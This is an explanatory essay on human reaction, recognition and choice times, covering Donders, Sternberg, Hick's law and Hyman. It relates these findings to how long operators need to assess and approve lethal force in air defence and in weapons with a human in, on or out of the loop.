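# Human Reaction Time and the Decision to Use Lethal Force

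## What happens between seeing a threat and firing on it?

Reaction time is the time between the start of a signal and the start of a person's response. Astronomers were the first to notice it. In 1820 the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel noticed that his colleagues recorded different times for a star crossing the hairline of a telescope, and he tried to correct for these personal differences. By the 1860s researchers were measuring such delays in the laboratory, partly to find out how long particular mental operations take.

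Small delays have large consequences when the response is to shoot. A police officer who sees a man pull something from his coat has to notice the movement, identify the object, choose what to do and then do it. An air-defence crew goes through much the same process with an unidentified aircraft, but radars, computers and radio links do part of the work and add delays. Where software also recommends targets, the person's part can be reduced to approving a recommendation on a screen. How long a person needs to do their part is a separate question from how much time the weapon and the enemy leave them.

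### From signal to shot

A possible target passes through four stages before anyone fires on it: perception, assessment, decision and execution.

Perception is noticing a signal. When a soldier at a checkpoint sees a car that does not slow down, his eyes and brain account for nearly the whole delay. An air-defence operator usually cannot see the aircraft and has to wait for a symbol to appear on a screen. Before it appears, the radar has to scan the right patch of sky, a computer has to collect enough echoes to establish a track (the system's record of one moving object), and a network may have to carry that track to the operator's station. According to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, network delays are common, and units with little computing power close to the fighting often work from buffered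 data rather than a live picture.

Assessment means deciding what an object is and whether anyone may attack it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the sequence for Patriot, the American air-defence missile system that he studied for more than 35 years as an army psychologist. The radar detects and classifies an object. People add outside information and context, then decide whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a unit may use force, make it a valid target. Computers can do much of the sorting, but Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Those cases, which also take people the longest to judge, are left to the operators, provided they have the time and expertise.

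The decision is whether to fire, hold fire or watch a little longer, and the person at the screen may not be the one who makes it. In the arrangement Hawley describes, a battalion headquarters coordinates several Patriot control stations, and an Air Force authority gives permission to engage (fire at a particular target). Some of the delay at this stage is therefore the time people take to think and talk to each other over a communications link.

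Execution starts with a movement. The soldier raises his rifle and pulls the trigger, and the bullet arrives almost at once. A Patriot operator makes a smaller movement, but then the command has to reach a launcher, and the missile has to leave it and fly to the target. The weapon causes these later delays, but the crew can sometimes still abort the missile in flight, so the last human chance to prevent a mistake may come after the launch.

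A long execution stage can also make a sound assessment out of date. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Somebody selected the formation, but it is unclear whether that choice still covers a lone tank found nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation.

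In practice the stages overlap. A soldier may raise his rifle while still working out what he sees, and new information can send an operator back from decision to assessment. Military writers describe much the same sequence as the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, in which a fighter observes events, works out what they mean, decides, acts, and begins again with the new situation. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains that the loop appeals to armed forces buying artificial intelligence because the side that completes it faster gains an advantage, and software can speed up observing and orienting.

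### Reaction time, response time and decision latency

Three measurements describe how long a person took, and they can differ greatly for the same event. Reaction time runs from the onset of the signal to the start of the response. Response time also includes the movement, such as raising and firing a gun. Psychologists often use these two terms interchangeably, which matters little when the response is a light key press but more when it is drawing a pistol. Decision latency is the time from the appearance of a possible target to the person's decision about it.

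Reaction time, response time and decision latency can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. A drone rises above the horizon at noon. Six seconds later, a radar system has established a track and put a symbol on the screen. After another six seconds, software has classified the drone as hostile and displays a recommendation to fire. The operator's hand begins to move one second later, and she presses the button a second after that. Measured from the recommendation, her reaction time was one second and her response time was two. Measured from the drone's appearance at noon, the decision latency was about thirteen seconds.

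These figures don't show how long she spent thinking about the drone. She could not have done anything for the first six seconds, because the drone was not yet on her screen. She had about seven seconds to think if she followed the symbol from when it appeared, but only about one if she first looked up when the recommendation appeared. Saying only that an operator "had thirteen seconds" would leave this out. Figures for the time available in real incidents need the same care, because it matters when the clock started and whether the person could see anything at that point.

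### Simple, recognition and choice reactions

In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, one of the first to time mental processes, divided reactions into three kinds based on what a person has to work out before moving.

A simple reaction involves one possible signal and one response, as when a sprinter starts at the gun. In a recognition reaction, the person must respond to some signals and ignore others, as when a patient in a waiting room stands up only at her own name. In a choice reaction, each signal has its own response. A driver approaching a junction brakes for a red light and keeps going for a green one, so he has to identify the colour and also pick the right action. Donders found that simple reactions were the fastest and choice reactions the slowest, with differences of fractions of a second.

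Decisions about lethal force rarely resemble the sprinter's start. A soldier who must fire at armed men and leave unarmed ones alone faces something closer to a recognition task, and an operator who can engage a track, hold fire or ask for further identification faces a choice task. In laboratory tests of all three kinds of reaction, however, the person knows beforehand what each signal means, just as a driver knows that red means stop. A symbol moving across a radar screen might be a bomber or an airliner off its route, and most of the operator's work is finding out which. Laboratory reaction times therefore measure how fast a person can act on a signal once they know its meaning. They put a lower limit on how quickly someone could fire, but leave out most of the assessment.

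### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe the person's place in this process in terms of a loop. The arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only if a person authorises the shot. An early definition from Human Rights Watch in 2012, quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), describes robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it fires and nobody can intervene. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published by War on the Rocks, uses the same three categories and notes that autonomy in this sense describes a machine's relationship to a person, not its intelligence, so a fairly crude device can be fully autonomous.

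Human slowness has opposite effects in the first two arrangements, because acting too late has the same result as not acting. If an operator in the loop takes too long to decide, the weapon doesn't fire at the target, and the people she is protecting may die. If she is on the loop, the weapon fires a shot she might have stopped. Patriot can work either way, depending on the mode its crew has selected.

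Time also determines whether a person is on or out of the loop. ARI, following the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, counts a weapon as fully autonomous when the human cannot observe and correct it in sufficient time. An operator with a working stop button is therefore still out of the loop if the weapon fires before she could have realized she should press it. Hawley defines a person on the loop as someone who receives status information from an intermediary, typically a computer, and steps in when necessary. A fault in that information can therefore conceal the need to step in.

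Official American terms differ a little. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon's policy directive, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons designed to let the operator intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security roughly equates semi-autonomous with "in the loop" and operator-supervised with "on the loop". In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon ninety days to review and update the directive.

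Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile in, provided that the operator keeps control of the selection. Of the four stages, the machine may therefore carry out nearly all of the perception and execution and much of the assessment. Having a person "in the loop" guarantees that the person acts before the weapon does, but it doesn't guarantee how much that person knows.

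A weapon's label can also change while its hardware stays the same. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission autonomously. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop. A different policy could take that decision away from the operator. The label depends, too, on which part of the engagement is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, uses the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, as an example. The pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is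 in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance, which is tolerable largely because the pilot has already assessed the target.

American doctrine may be moving away from the first arrangement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of the military's targeting principles. The revised text describes systems in which a human initiates actions as current practice, and systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors as a future possibility. Under the revision, AI is also expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

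### Pressing a button and reviewing a target

A person can press an approval button in a fraction of a second, and doing so meets the definition of a human in the loop even if they reviewed nothing first.

ARI illustrates this with an imagined naval intelligence officer on a destroyer in the South China Sea. Her targeting system has combined satellite images, intercepted signals and records of past movements, and it shows 94 per cent confidence that a fast attack craft is closing on the carrier group. She has time to read the figure but not to ask what lies in the other six per cent, whether the intercepted signal really comes from the boat in the picture, or whether the software's training data included this type of hull from this angle. She approves the strike and the system logs her approval. She has made a choice reaction, approve or refuse, to a recommendation on a screen, and has assessed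 very little about the boat. ARI wrote the scene to argue for a legal minimum delay, and it is not evidence of how often such things happen.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe a fuller standard in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer on the disputed idea that people must have real and not merely nominal control over the use of force. They call for informed, conscious decisions, enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful, and a properly tested weapon with trained operators. The officer's decision was conscious but hardly informed. A longer pause might have helped her learn more about the target and the context, if she had some way to investigate them, but it could not have made up for the fact that nobody had tested the system against that type of boat.

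Her task therefore has three parts that take different amounts of time. Reacting to the recommendation is quick, and understanding the situation around the ship takes longer. Checking the recommendation is a separate step, because somebody has to fetch and read evidence that does not simply repeat the software's conclusion, such as the original images or a report from another vessel. Some of this work can begin before the recommendation appears. An officer who had followed the same boat for an hour and had already compared the signal with the pictures might press the button just as fast with good reason, and the log entry would be the same.

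## How long do simple, recognition and choice reactions take?

A young adult waiting for a light to come on presses a key about 200 milliseconds (ms), or a fifth of a second, after it does. Having to identify the signal first, or to choose between several keys, adds anything from a few tens of milliseconds to about 300 ms. The figures depend on the task, the equipment and the person's state, and writers often repeat them without saying how they were measured.

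### Donders's experiments

Until about 1850, many scholars believed that thought took no time. *Modern Mental Chronometry*, a review of reaction-time research by Meyer, Osman and colleagues (1988), quotes the physiologist Johannes Müller, who predicted in 1838 that nobody would ever measure the speed of nervous action. Hermann von Helmholtz measured it about twelve years later. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, he gave people a very weak electric shock on a small patch of skin and asked them to move a hand or their teeth as soon as they felt it. He found that nerve signals travel at about 50 metres per second, far slower than sound.

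After Helmholtz had timed whole reactions, Donders, working in Utrecht, wanted to time the thinking involved in them. The University of Nottingham's *The value of reaction times and error rates in psychology* quotes his explanation that he would add a mental step to a simple reaction and measure how much longer it took.

Donders's equipment recorded time as distance. In the 1865 study *Physiological time of mental processes*, de Jaager and Donders used a metronome and a kymograph, a turning drum on which a stylus draws a line. Three years later, in *The speed of mental processes*, Donders used a phonautograph, in which sound shakes a membrane and a stylus records the vibrations. If one person speaks and another answers, both voices mark the same trace, and the gap between the marks shows how long the answer took. He also had an instrument he named the noematachograph, from the Greek words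 for thought, speed and writing.

The signals in his best-known experiment were spoken syllables. In the simple task, which he labelled *a*, the participant knew that the experimenter would say "ki" and repeated it as fast as possible. In the choice task, *b*, the experimenter might say any of several syllables, and the participant repeated whichever one came. In the recognition task, *c*, the syllable again varied, but the participant repeated only "ki" and stayed silent after any other syllable.

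Donders reasoned that the recognition task required people to tell the syllables apart but not to choose an answer, since they always knew what they would say if they said anything. The choice task required both. He could therefore estimate the time for each mental step by subtraction:

time to tell the signals apart = *c* − *a*

time to choose a response = *b* − *c*

In round numbers close to those usually quoted for Donders's experiment, the simple task takes 200 ms, recognition 240 ms and choice 285 ms. Telling the syllables apart therefore takes 240 − 200 = 40 ms, and choosing which one to say takes 285 − 240 = 45 ms. Hearing the syllable and starting to speak take the other 200 ms. *One hundred fifty years after Donders* (Roelofs, 2018) replicated the experiment and modeled the results.

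### Objections to the subtraction

Meyer and colleagues identify two strong assumptions behind this arithmetic. The mental steps must follow one another without overlapping, so that their durations add up to the reaction time. It must also be possible to add a step without changing the others. Suppose a driver estimates how long she spends at a petrol station by subtracting the time of a journey without a stop from the time of a journey with one. The answer is right only if she drives at the same speed both times. If she hurries because she has to stop, she will underestimate how long the stop took.

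One objection was that the recognition task also involves a choice, since a participant who must answer "ki" and ignore "ko" has to decide whether to speak. If that choice takes time, *c* − *a* overestimates the time needed to tell the syllables apart, and *b* − *c* underestimates the time needed to choose a response. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first official laboratory of experimental psychology, tried to avoid the problem with a new task, in which people made the same response to every signal but waited until they thought they had identified it. This removed the choice, but the experimenter had to trust that participants had waited, because a key press looks the same whether or not the person has finished identifying the signal.

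Experiments on attention raised a more serious difficulty. In *Mind* in 1895, the psychologist Edward Titchener collected evidence that even a simple reaction has no single duration. In Ludwig Lange's experiments at Wundt's laboratory, three observers reacted to a sound in 123 to 137 ms when they concentrated on the movement, and in 223 to 230 ms when they concentrated on the sound. The difference of about 100 ms is more than twice the 40 ms in the worked subtraction above. People can concentrate on the movement in a simple task but have to attend to the signal in a recognition task. Subtracting the simple time from the recognition time may therefore measure a shift of attention as well as the time needed to tell two signals apart.

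Titchener's evidence was less consistent than Lange's figures. James McKeen Cattell found practically no difference between attending to the movement and attending to the signal in most of his observers, and one observer was slower when attending to the movement. Titchener concluded that the effect was real but that only people with a suitable disposition showed it. He had left seven participants out of his own experiment with lights because they could not react consistently, which probably made the effect look more regular than it is. Some of the speed gained by attending to the movement came from starting to move before knowing what had happened. The Leipzig laboratory taught that people who concentrated on the movement made premature and mistaken responses, while those who concentrated on the signal made none.

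By about 1900, such criticism had damaged the method's reputation, and Meyer and colleagues describe the next fifty years as a dark age for reaction-time research.

### Sternberg's additive factors

In 1969 the American psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a way to study mental stages without adding or removing any. In his additive-factors method, the experimenter keeps the task the same but changes the conditions, such as how clearly people can see the signal or how awkward the response is. The experimenter then checks whether two such changes together cause a delay equal to the sum of their separate delays.

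In an invented example, an operator presses one key for a hostile symbol and another for a friendly one, and takes 500 ms on average. Dimming the screen raises her average to 550 ms. With the brightness restored but the keys swapped, so that the hostile key is on the unexpected side, she averages 580 ms. If dimming affects only the stage at which she reads the symbol, and swapping only the stage at which she selects a key, doing both should add 50 + 80 = 130 ms and give 630 ms. An average of 680 ms would mean that the dim screen slows her more when the keys are swapped. Sternberg would take that as a sign that the two changes affect at least one stage in common.

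This avoids the weakest part of Donders's method, because the operator does the same job throughout, but it doesn't show how long each stage lasts. Dimming the screen added 50 ms to the reading stage in the example, but that stage might last 100 ms or 300 ms in total. Sternberg also kept Donders's assumption that stages follow one another. Meyer and colleagues treat it as an open question whether mental processes run in strict sequence or partly at the same time, and whether one process passes on partial results before it has finished. If processes overlap, as they do when a soldier raises his rifle before he is sure what he sees, there may be no correct way to divide the time between recognition and decision.

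### Average simple reactions and the spread around them

Total reaction times are easier to establish than their parts. *The Scientific Method* (Kosinski and Cummings, 1999), a laboratory exercise for biology students at Clemson University, includes a literature review that many later writers have used. According to the review, the accepted average reaction times for college-age people have been 190 ms for light and 160 ms for sound for about a century. Francis Galton, who tested thousands of Londoners in the nineteenth century, reported 187 ms and 158 ms for teenagers. The reaction to sound may be faster because sound takes only 8 to 10 ms to reach the brain, while a visual signal takes 20 to 40 ms, but a sufficiently intense signal can remove the difference.

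Brightness matters too. In 1920 the French psychologist Henri Piéron expressed its effect on reaction time (RT) as

RT = a / (I + b) + K

where I is the intensity of the signal, measured in multiples of the faintest one a person can detect, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. (They have nothing to do with Donders's task labels.) As the light gets brighter the fraction shrinks, and the reaction time approaches K, which Piéron considered an irreducible minimum. Teichner and Krebs (1971), in *Predicting Human Performance II*, a report for the US Navy, reviewed later work and analysed 14 studies of reactions to a flash of light. They point out that b differed greatly from one set of data to another. They also cite experiments by Bartlett and MacLeod in which K itself rose with the brightness of the background, so the supposed minimum depends on the viewing conditions. In the same experiments,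 reaction times rose very steeply as a weaker flash became hard to distinguish from its background. An operator watching for a faint symbol on a bright screen is in something like that position.

Computer tests tend to give longer times than Galton's. The University of Nottingham puts typical simple reaction times at 200 to 350 ms and says that having to choose usually adds 100 to 300 ms. In a common modern test, which PsyToolkit offers online, people press the space bar when a black cross appears in a white square. In the choice version, the cross appears in one of four squares, and each square has its own key.

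Part of the increase comes from the equipment. A screen that redraws 60 times a second may take up to 17 ms to show a signal, and the keyboard and software add further delays. These delays count as part of the person's reaction time unless the experimenter measures and subtracts them. Subtracting a simple reaction time from a choice reaction time measured on the same computer largely removes them. But they still affect a comparison between a time from a home computer and one from Galton's apparatus, so a gap of 20 or 30 ms between the two is poor evidence that people have become slower.

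An average also hides how much one person varies. Because signals take time to reach the brain and commands take time to reach the muscles, many researchers doubt any reaction faster than a limit between 100 and 200 ms. A faster response usually means the person started to move before the signal came. Slow reactions have no comparable limit, and a moment's inattention can produce a very slow one. If someone responds in 200 ms nine times and in 600 ms once, her average is 240 ms, although she never took 240 ms, and her median is 200 ms. If she is guarding a gate, the 600 ms reaction may matter more than either figure.

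Researchers deal with this variation by collecting many responses. According to Kosinski and Cummings, a typical professional experiment tests about 20 people, each of whom reacts 100 to 200 times in every condition. That is enough to compare two tasks, but 20 people, often students, are a weak basis for a norm that should apply to soldiers and radar operators of all ages.

### Where do 220 and 384 milliseconds come from?

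Popular accounts of reaction time often cite 220 ms for a simple reaction and 384 ms for a recognition reaction. These figures usually spread through Kosinski's literature review, which attributes both to the psychologist Donald Laming's 1968 book, *Information Theory of Choice-Reaction Times*. The review gives no page number and does not describe the task, the participants or the equipment.

The label "recognition" may be wrong for the 384 ms average. The title of Laming's book refers to choice reactions, and the 164 ms gap between the two averages is within the 100 to 300 ms that the University of Nottingham says a choice adds. The gap is also about four times the 40 ms in the worked example of Donders's subtraction. The 384 ms could therefore come from a choice task, or from a recognition task in which the signals were hard to tell apart. The review makes a mistake on a related point,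 stating that Donders found recognition reactions to be the slowest of the three kinds, when he found that choice reactions were.

Figures from the same review are widely repeated. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements hosted at Harvard, gives the review's ranges of 180 to 200 ms for light and 140 to 160 ms for sound, crediting Kosinski. *Reaction times*, a short magazine-style table, mislabels the 220 and 384 ms figures. It gives 220 ms as the time for an involuntary response such as a blink and 384 ms for a voluntary one such as braking to avoid an obstacle. But pressing a key when a light comes on is voluntary, even though it is a simple reaction. Braking time also includes moving a foot to the pedal, which makes it a response time.

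An average of 220 ms for a simple reaction to a light is believable, since it is slightly above the traditional 190 ms and near the bottom of the range for computer tests. The 384 ms figure is less reliable. It may well be a correct average for some experiment, but it is not a constant of human performance, so it is not a sound basis for calculating how long a guard needs to recognise a weapon.

### What counts as recognition?

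Kosinski and Cummings define a recognition task as Donders did. In one test from their student exercise, people hear a high or a low tone and must press the space bar only for the high one. They cite a 1973 experiment with much the same design, in which people reacted faster to a tone when it was the only one they might hear.

But the review also uses the word for a task that involves searching memory. Sternberg gave people a short list of items to remember, then showed them a single item and asked whether it had been on the list. Reaction times rose from 420 ms for a list of one item to 630 ms for a list of six, or by about 40 ms for every item added. His participants answered yes or no by pulling one of two levers, so in Donders's terms this was a choice reaction. The length of the list had a large effect even though the number of possible answers stayed at two. (Adding more possible answers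 slows people down as well, but in a different pattern.)

Other authors use the labels differently. A teaching page from Mississippi State University uses "choice reaction time" for Donders's recognition task, in which people respond to a "go" signal and do nothing after a "no go" signal. The name follows from Wundt's objection that participants in this task have to choose whether to respond. Two textbooks can therefore give different times for "choice reactions" without disagreeing about any experiment.

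An experimenter can time a "no" answer if the person pulls a lever to give it, but not if the person correctly does nothing, because there is no movement to time. An average from Donders's recognition task therefore covers only the trials on which people responded. Applied to a soldier at a checkpoint, it would describe how quickly he fires at an armed man, but not how long he needs to conclude that another man is unarmed.

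### Warning, age, fatigue and distraction

In a typical laboratory experiment, a light or tone warns participants shortly before each signal so that they will be alert. Simple reactions are fastest when the warning always comes about 300 ms before the signal, and they slow down as the wait grows longer. Kosinski and Cummings cite a review that found some benefit even from a warning five minutes ahead. A sentry who has heard nothing for hours gets no such warning, so he will react more slowly than the usual averages.

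People react fastest at a moderate level of arousal and more slowly when they are too relaxed or too tense. They also react faster when the same signal comes several times in a row than when signals are mixed. An air-defence crew that has watched a long run of friendly aircraft might therefore respond quickly to the next friendly one and more slowly to a different kind of track, although the experiments behind this finding used far simpler signals than a radar picture.

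Reaction times shorten from childhood into the late twenties, lengthen slowly until the fifties or sixties, and then lengthen faster. Slower nerves do not seem to be the main cause of the lengthening. Kosinski and Cummings report one suggested reason, that older people take more care and monitor their responses more closely. If so, older people may use some of the extra time to avoid mistakes, and a unit that picked its operators purely for speed might lose some of that caution.

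Distraction also slows reactions, an effect that Clemson's students reliably reproduced with music or people talking. They tested caffeine repeatedly and usually found no significant difference, though groups as small as theirs could easily miss a modest effect. The review gives no standard delay for distraction, and I wouldn't expect one, because the delay must depend on the distraction and on how much attention the task needs.

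Mental fatigue slows reactions more than muscular fatigue does. Kosinski and Cummings report that sleepiness has the greatest effect, while an experiment on purely muscular fatigue found none. They also cite a 1953 study in which tiredness slowed people more on complicated tasks than on simple ones. A tired operator might still press a button promptly when a light comes on, but slow down when she has to tell one symbol from another.

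## Why does a choice slow down as the options multiply?

People take longer to pick the right response when more responses are possible. In 1885 the psychologist Julius Merkel extended Donders's choice task by varying the number of possible signals, and found that each added signal increased reaction time, but by less than the one before. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020), a review for designers of human-computer interfaces, reports that a researcher named Blank described the relationship as logarithmic in 1934 but did not explain it. The British psychologist William Edmund Hick offered an explanation in 1952, and psychologists now call the relationship Hick's law.

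### Hick's lamps and keys

Hick arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle and connected them to a device that lit one at random every five seconds. The participant rested each finger on a Morse key that matched one of the lamps. When a lamp came on, the participant pressed its key, and the apparatus marked both events on a moving strip of paper.

Hick based one of the best-known laws in psychology on experiments with two people, both highly trained. In the first experiment, he was the only participant. He practised for more than 8,000 trials, then varied the number of lamps in use from two to ten and discarded his wrong answers. In the second, he and one other person made errors on purpose so that he could see how much information got through when they hurried.

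His times fitted a logarithm. The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log₂, is how many times one has to double 1 to reach it, so log₂ 8 is 3. For *n* equally likely lamps, Hick's formula is

RT = k × log₂(n + 1)

where k is the simple reaction time. If k is 0.20 seconds, one lamp gives 0.20 s, three lamps give 0.40 s and seven give 0.60 s. The added 1 stands for the possibility that no lamp has come on. A participant has to decide whether anything has happened as well as which lamp it was, so with seven lamps there are eight possibilities to tell apart.

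Researchers have disagreed about whether the 1 belongs in Hick's formula. If uncertainty about *when* a signal will come acts like an extra option, then changing the wait between the warning and the signal should change choice reaction times. Teichner and Krebs (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance IV*, pooled the results of 59 studies and found that changing the wait made very little difference. They preferred a formula without the 1 and with a separate term for the simple reaction. The psychologist Alan Welford had compared the two formulas in 1968 and judged that Hick's fitted better. The disagreement matters mainly when there are few options. Adding the 1 raises the logarithm from 1 to 1.58 for two lamps, but only from 3 to 3.17 for eight.

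### Hyman and the bit

Hick borrowed his explanation from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures information in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Four equally likely options need two bits, eight need three, and n need log₂ n. Hick treated a person as a communication channel that takes in information at a steady rate. On this view, a choice among eight lamps takes longer than a choice between two because the person must take in more information.

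If that is right, the number of lamps should not be the only thing that matters. A lamp that almost always comes on tells the participant little when it does, so a series dominated by one lamp should produce faster reactions on average. The American psychologist Ray Hyman tested this in 1953. He gave each lamp a name, and participants said the name aloud when the lamp lit. He varied the uncertainty by changing the number of lamps, by lighting some more often than others, and by introducing rules of succession, such as one lamp always following another. To measure the average uncertainty, H, he used Shannon's formula:

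H = the sum, over all the signals, of p × log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability of each signal. When all the signals are equally likely, H equals log₂ n. Hyman proposed that reaction time rises in a straight line with H, at least from zero to three bits:

RT = a + bH

Here a is the part of the reaction time that does not depend on the number of options, and b is the extra time per bit, which psychologists call the slope.

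With illustrative values of a = 0.20 s and b = 0.15 s per bit, two equally likely options carry one bit and give a reaction time of 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 s. Four options carry two bits and give 0.50 s, and eight carry three bits and give 0.65 s. Each doubling adds 0.15 s, so going from two options to four adds as much time as going from four to eight.

### One hostile track among many friendly ones

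Now suppose an operator has one key for hostile tracks and another for friendly ones, each symbol clearly shows which kind it is, and one track in sixteen is hostile. The average uncertainty is (1/16 × 4) + (15/16 × 0.093), or about 0.34 bits, so the formula gives an average reaction time of 0.25 s. With equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, the average would be 0.35 s.

The average improves because nearly all the tracks are friendly. If the formula also held for individual signals, with each signal's own information, log₂(1/p), in place of H, a friendly track would take about 0.21 s and a hostile one 0.80 s. The operator would then take nearly four times as long to respond to the tracks that matter most.

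Hyman's data support the direction of this prediction better than its size. His averages for whole series lay close to the line, but participants tended to answer individual rare signals faster than the line predicts. Paul Fitts and two colleagues found the same for very improbable signals in 1963, according to Liu and colleagues. In every two-choice experiment that Teichner and Krebs collected, people answered the rarer signal more slowly, but the differences were small compared with the effect of adding options. Teichner and Krebs advised using the formula only for equally likely signals until better data existed. The predicted 0.80 s is therefore probably too long, although people would still be likely to answer a hostile track more slowly than a friendly one.

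How quickly people respond to a signal depends on the number of possible signals as well as on that signal's own probability. In a 1965 experiment by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory, a signal appeared on 75 per cent of trials in both conditions, but people responded to it more slowly when it was one of four possible signals than when it was one of two.

Expectation also affects reaction time. In 1970, Hinrichs and Krainz asked people to guess which signal would come next, and people responded faster when they had guessed correctly. A wrong guess slowed them just as much even when the actual signal required the same response as the predicted one, so they had apparently prepared for a particular signal.

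### Why a logarithm?

In one of several mechanisms Hick considered, a person finds the right answer through yes-or-no tests that each eliminate half the remaining options. With eight lamps, the first test might separate the left half of the display from the right, the second the upper lamps from the lower, and the third the last two from each other. If each test took the same time, choosing among eight lamps would take three times as long as choosing between two, so the time would grow with the logarithm of the number of options.

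The comparison with a communication channel has drawn more criticism. Shannon's result about how briefly messages can be encoded depends on sophisticated coding. Donald Laming, whose 1968 book is the supposed source of the 384 ms figure, objected that a choice-reaction experiment presents signals one at a time, which leaves no opportunity for such coding. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes his objection and notes that researchers have regularly disputed this use of information theory. Hick's measurements could still be right even if this explanation is wrong and people are not channels in Shannon's sense.

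Other explanations of the slowing don't treat the person as an information channel. When an experimenter adds lamps, each lamp comes on less often and after a longer gap. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* raises the possibility that some of the slowing attributed to the number of options comes from using each pairing of lamp and response less often and less recently. Adding lamps also usually means using more fingers. The two experiments in *A model of the uncertainty effects in choice reaction time* suggest that choosing which part of the body should respond accounts for a substantial part of the delay.

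Competition between responses may also contribute. In *Proximal procrastination of saccades*, people took an average of 37 ms longer to begin an eye movement when they could look at either of two rings than when there was only one. The researchers found evidence that the two possible movements inhibited each other as each built up towards starting. Earlier studies had reported little or no such slowing in eye movements. The participants in this study could look at either ring, whereas Hick's had one correct key, so the result is only indirect evidence about his task.

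### Practice and natural pairings

The slope varies from task to task. Liu and colleagues put it at about 200 ms per bit in Hick's experiment and describe other tasks in which it is close to zero. Much of the difference depends on stimulus-response compatibility, which is how naturally a response goes with its signal. For example, pressing the left key for a left-hand light is more compatible than pressing the right key.

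In 1959 Alfred Leonard had people rest their fingers on small vibrators and press whichever one vibrated. They took about the same time however many vibrators were in use. The number of possible digits also makes almost no difference when people read a digit aloud. Hyman's task was much less natural, because his participants had to learn a name for each lamp. Liu and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people selected a highlighted command on a screen, and found slopes of 32, 8 and 4 ms per bit in different conditions. Going from two options to eight adds two bits, which means an extra 400 ms at Hick's slope but only 8 ms at the lowest of these.

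Practice also flattens the slope. Teichner and Krebs fitted equations to studies in which people pressed a key in answer to a digit, and to others in which they pressed a key that matched the position of a light. The equations give these approximate reaction times:

| Task | Practice trials | Two options | Eight options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, press its key | 100 | 0.53 s | 1.11 s |
| Digit, press its key | 10,000 | 0.33 s | 0.67 s |
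| Light, press matching key | 100 | 0.30 s | 0.62 s |
| Light, press matching key | 10,000 | 0.26 s | 0.52 s |

Practice helps more with digits than with lights, probably because people have to learn which key goes with each digit, while a light already shows the key's position. After 10,000 trials, choosing among eight options still takes about twice as long as choosing between two in both tasks.

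It is uncertain whether practice can remove the difference altogether. Mowbray and Rhoades reported in 1959 that, after 45,000 trials, choosing among four lights took no longer than choosing between two. Welford suspected that many such studies had not properly controlled how often people practised each response. Robert Seibel found almost no difference between 31 and 1,023 possible signals after more than 75,000 trials, but his times were so much shorter than everybody else's that Teichner and Krebs added 0.22 s to them before including them in their analysis. Hyman's participants still showed a sizeable effect after 15,000 trials. Teichner and Krebs estimated that the effect would take more than a million trials to disappear in the digit task, but this estimate depends on their arbitrary assumption that nobody would get faster than 0.20 s.

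The straight line also fails when there are very many options. Liu and colleagues limit the law to simple tasks with one to four bits of uncertainty, or two to sixteen equally likely options. Beyond that range, the law usually predicts times that are too long. With the illustrative values above, a thousand options would take about 1.7 s, but Fitts and Michael Posner noted in 1967 that choice reactions seldom take more than a second, whatever the number of signals. The limit depends on the task. In one word-naming experiment, reaction times followed the line up to about ten bits.

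### From lamps to radar tracks

Liu and colleagues point out that Hick's law predicts a faster choice when all the options are shown together, although designers often cite it as a reason to show fewer at a time. With a = 0.20 s and b = 0.15 s per bit, choosing among 32 commands on one screen takes 0.95 s. If an operator first chooses one of four categories and then one of eight commands, the two choices take 0.50 s and 0.65 s, or 1.15 s in total, because each choice includes the fixed 0.20 s. Categories may still help in practice, since the operator also has to find the command on the screen, and the formula doesn't include search time.

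When an operator searches tracks one by one for the right one, her time rises in proportion to their number rather than logarithmically, so twelve tracks take about twice as long as six. If she has to compare every track with every other, perhaps to see which aircraft are flying together, six tracks require 15 comparisons and twelve require 66. Search time does grow logarithmically in some tasks, such as looking up a name in an alphabetical list, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating every logarithmic curve as a case of Hick's law.

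The experiments behind the law involved almost no ambiguity. Teichner and Krebs included only studies that used simple, thoroughly familiar signals, such as single lights, digits and colours, with nothing on the display to obscure or distract from them. They also excluded the reaction times of wrong responses.

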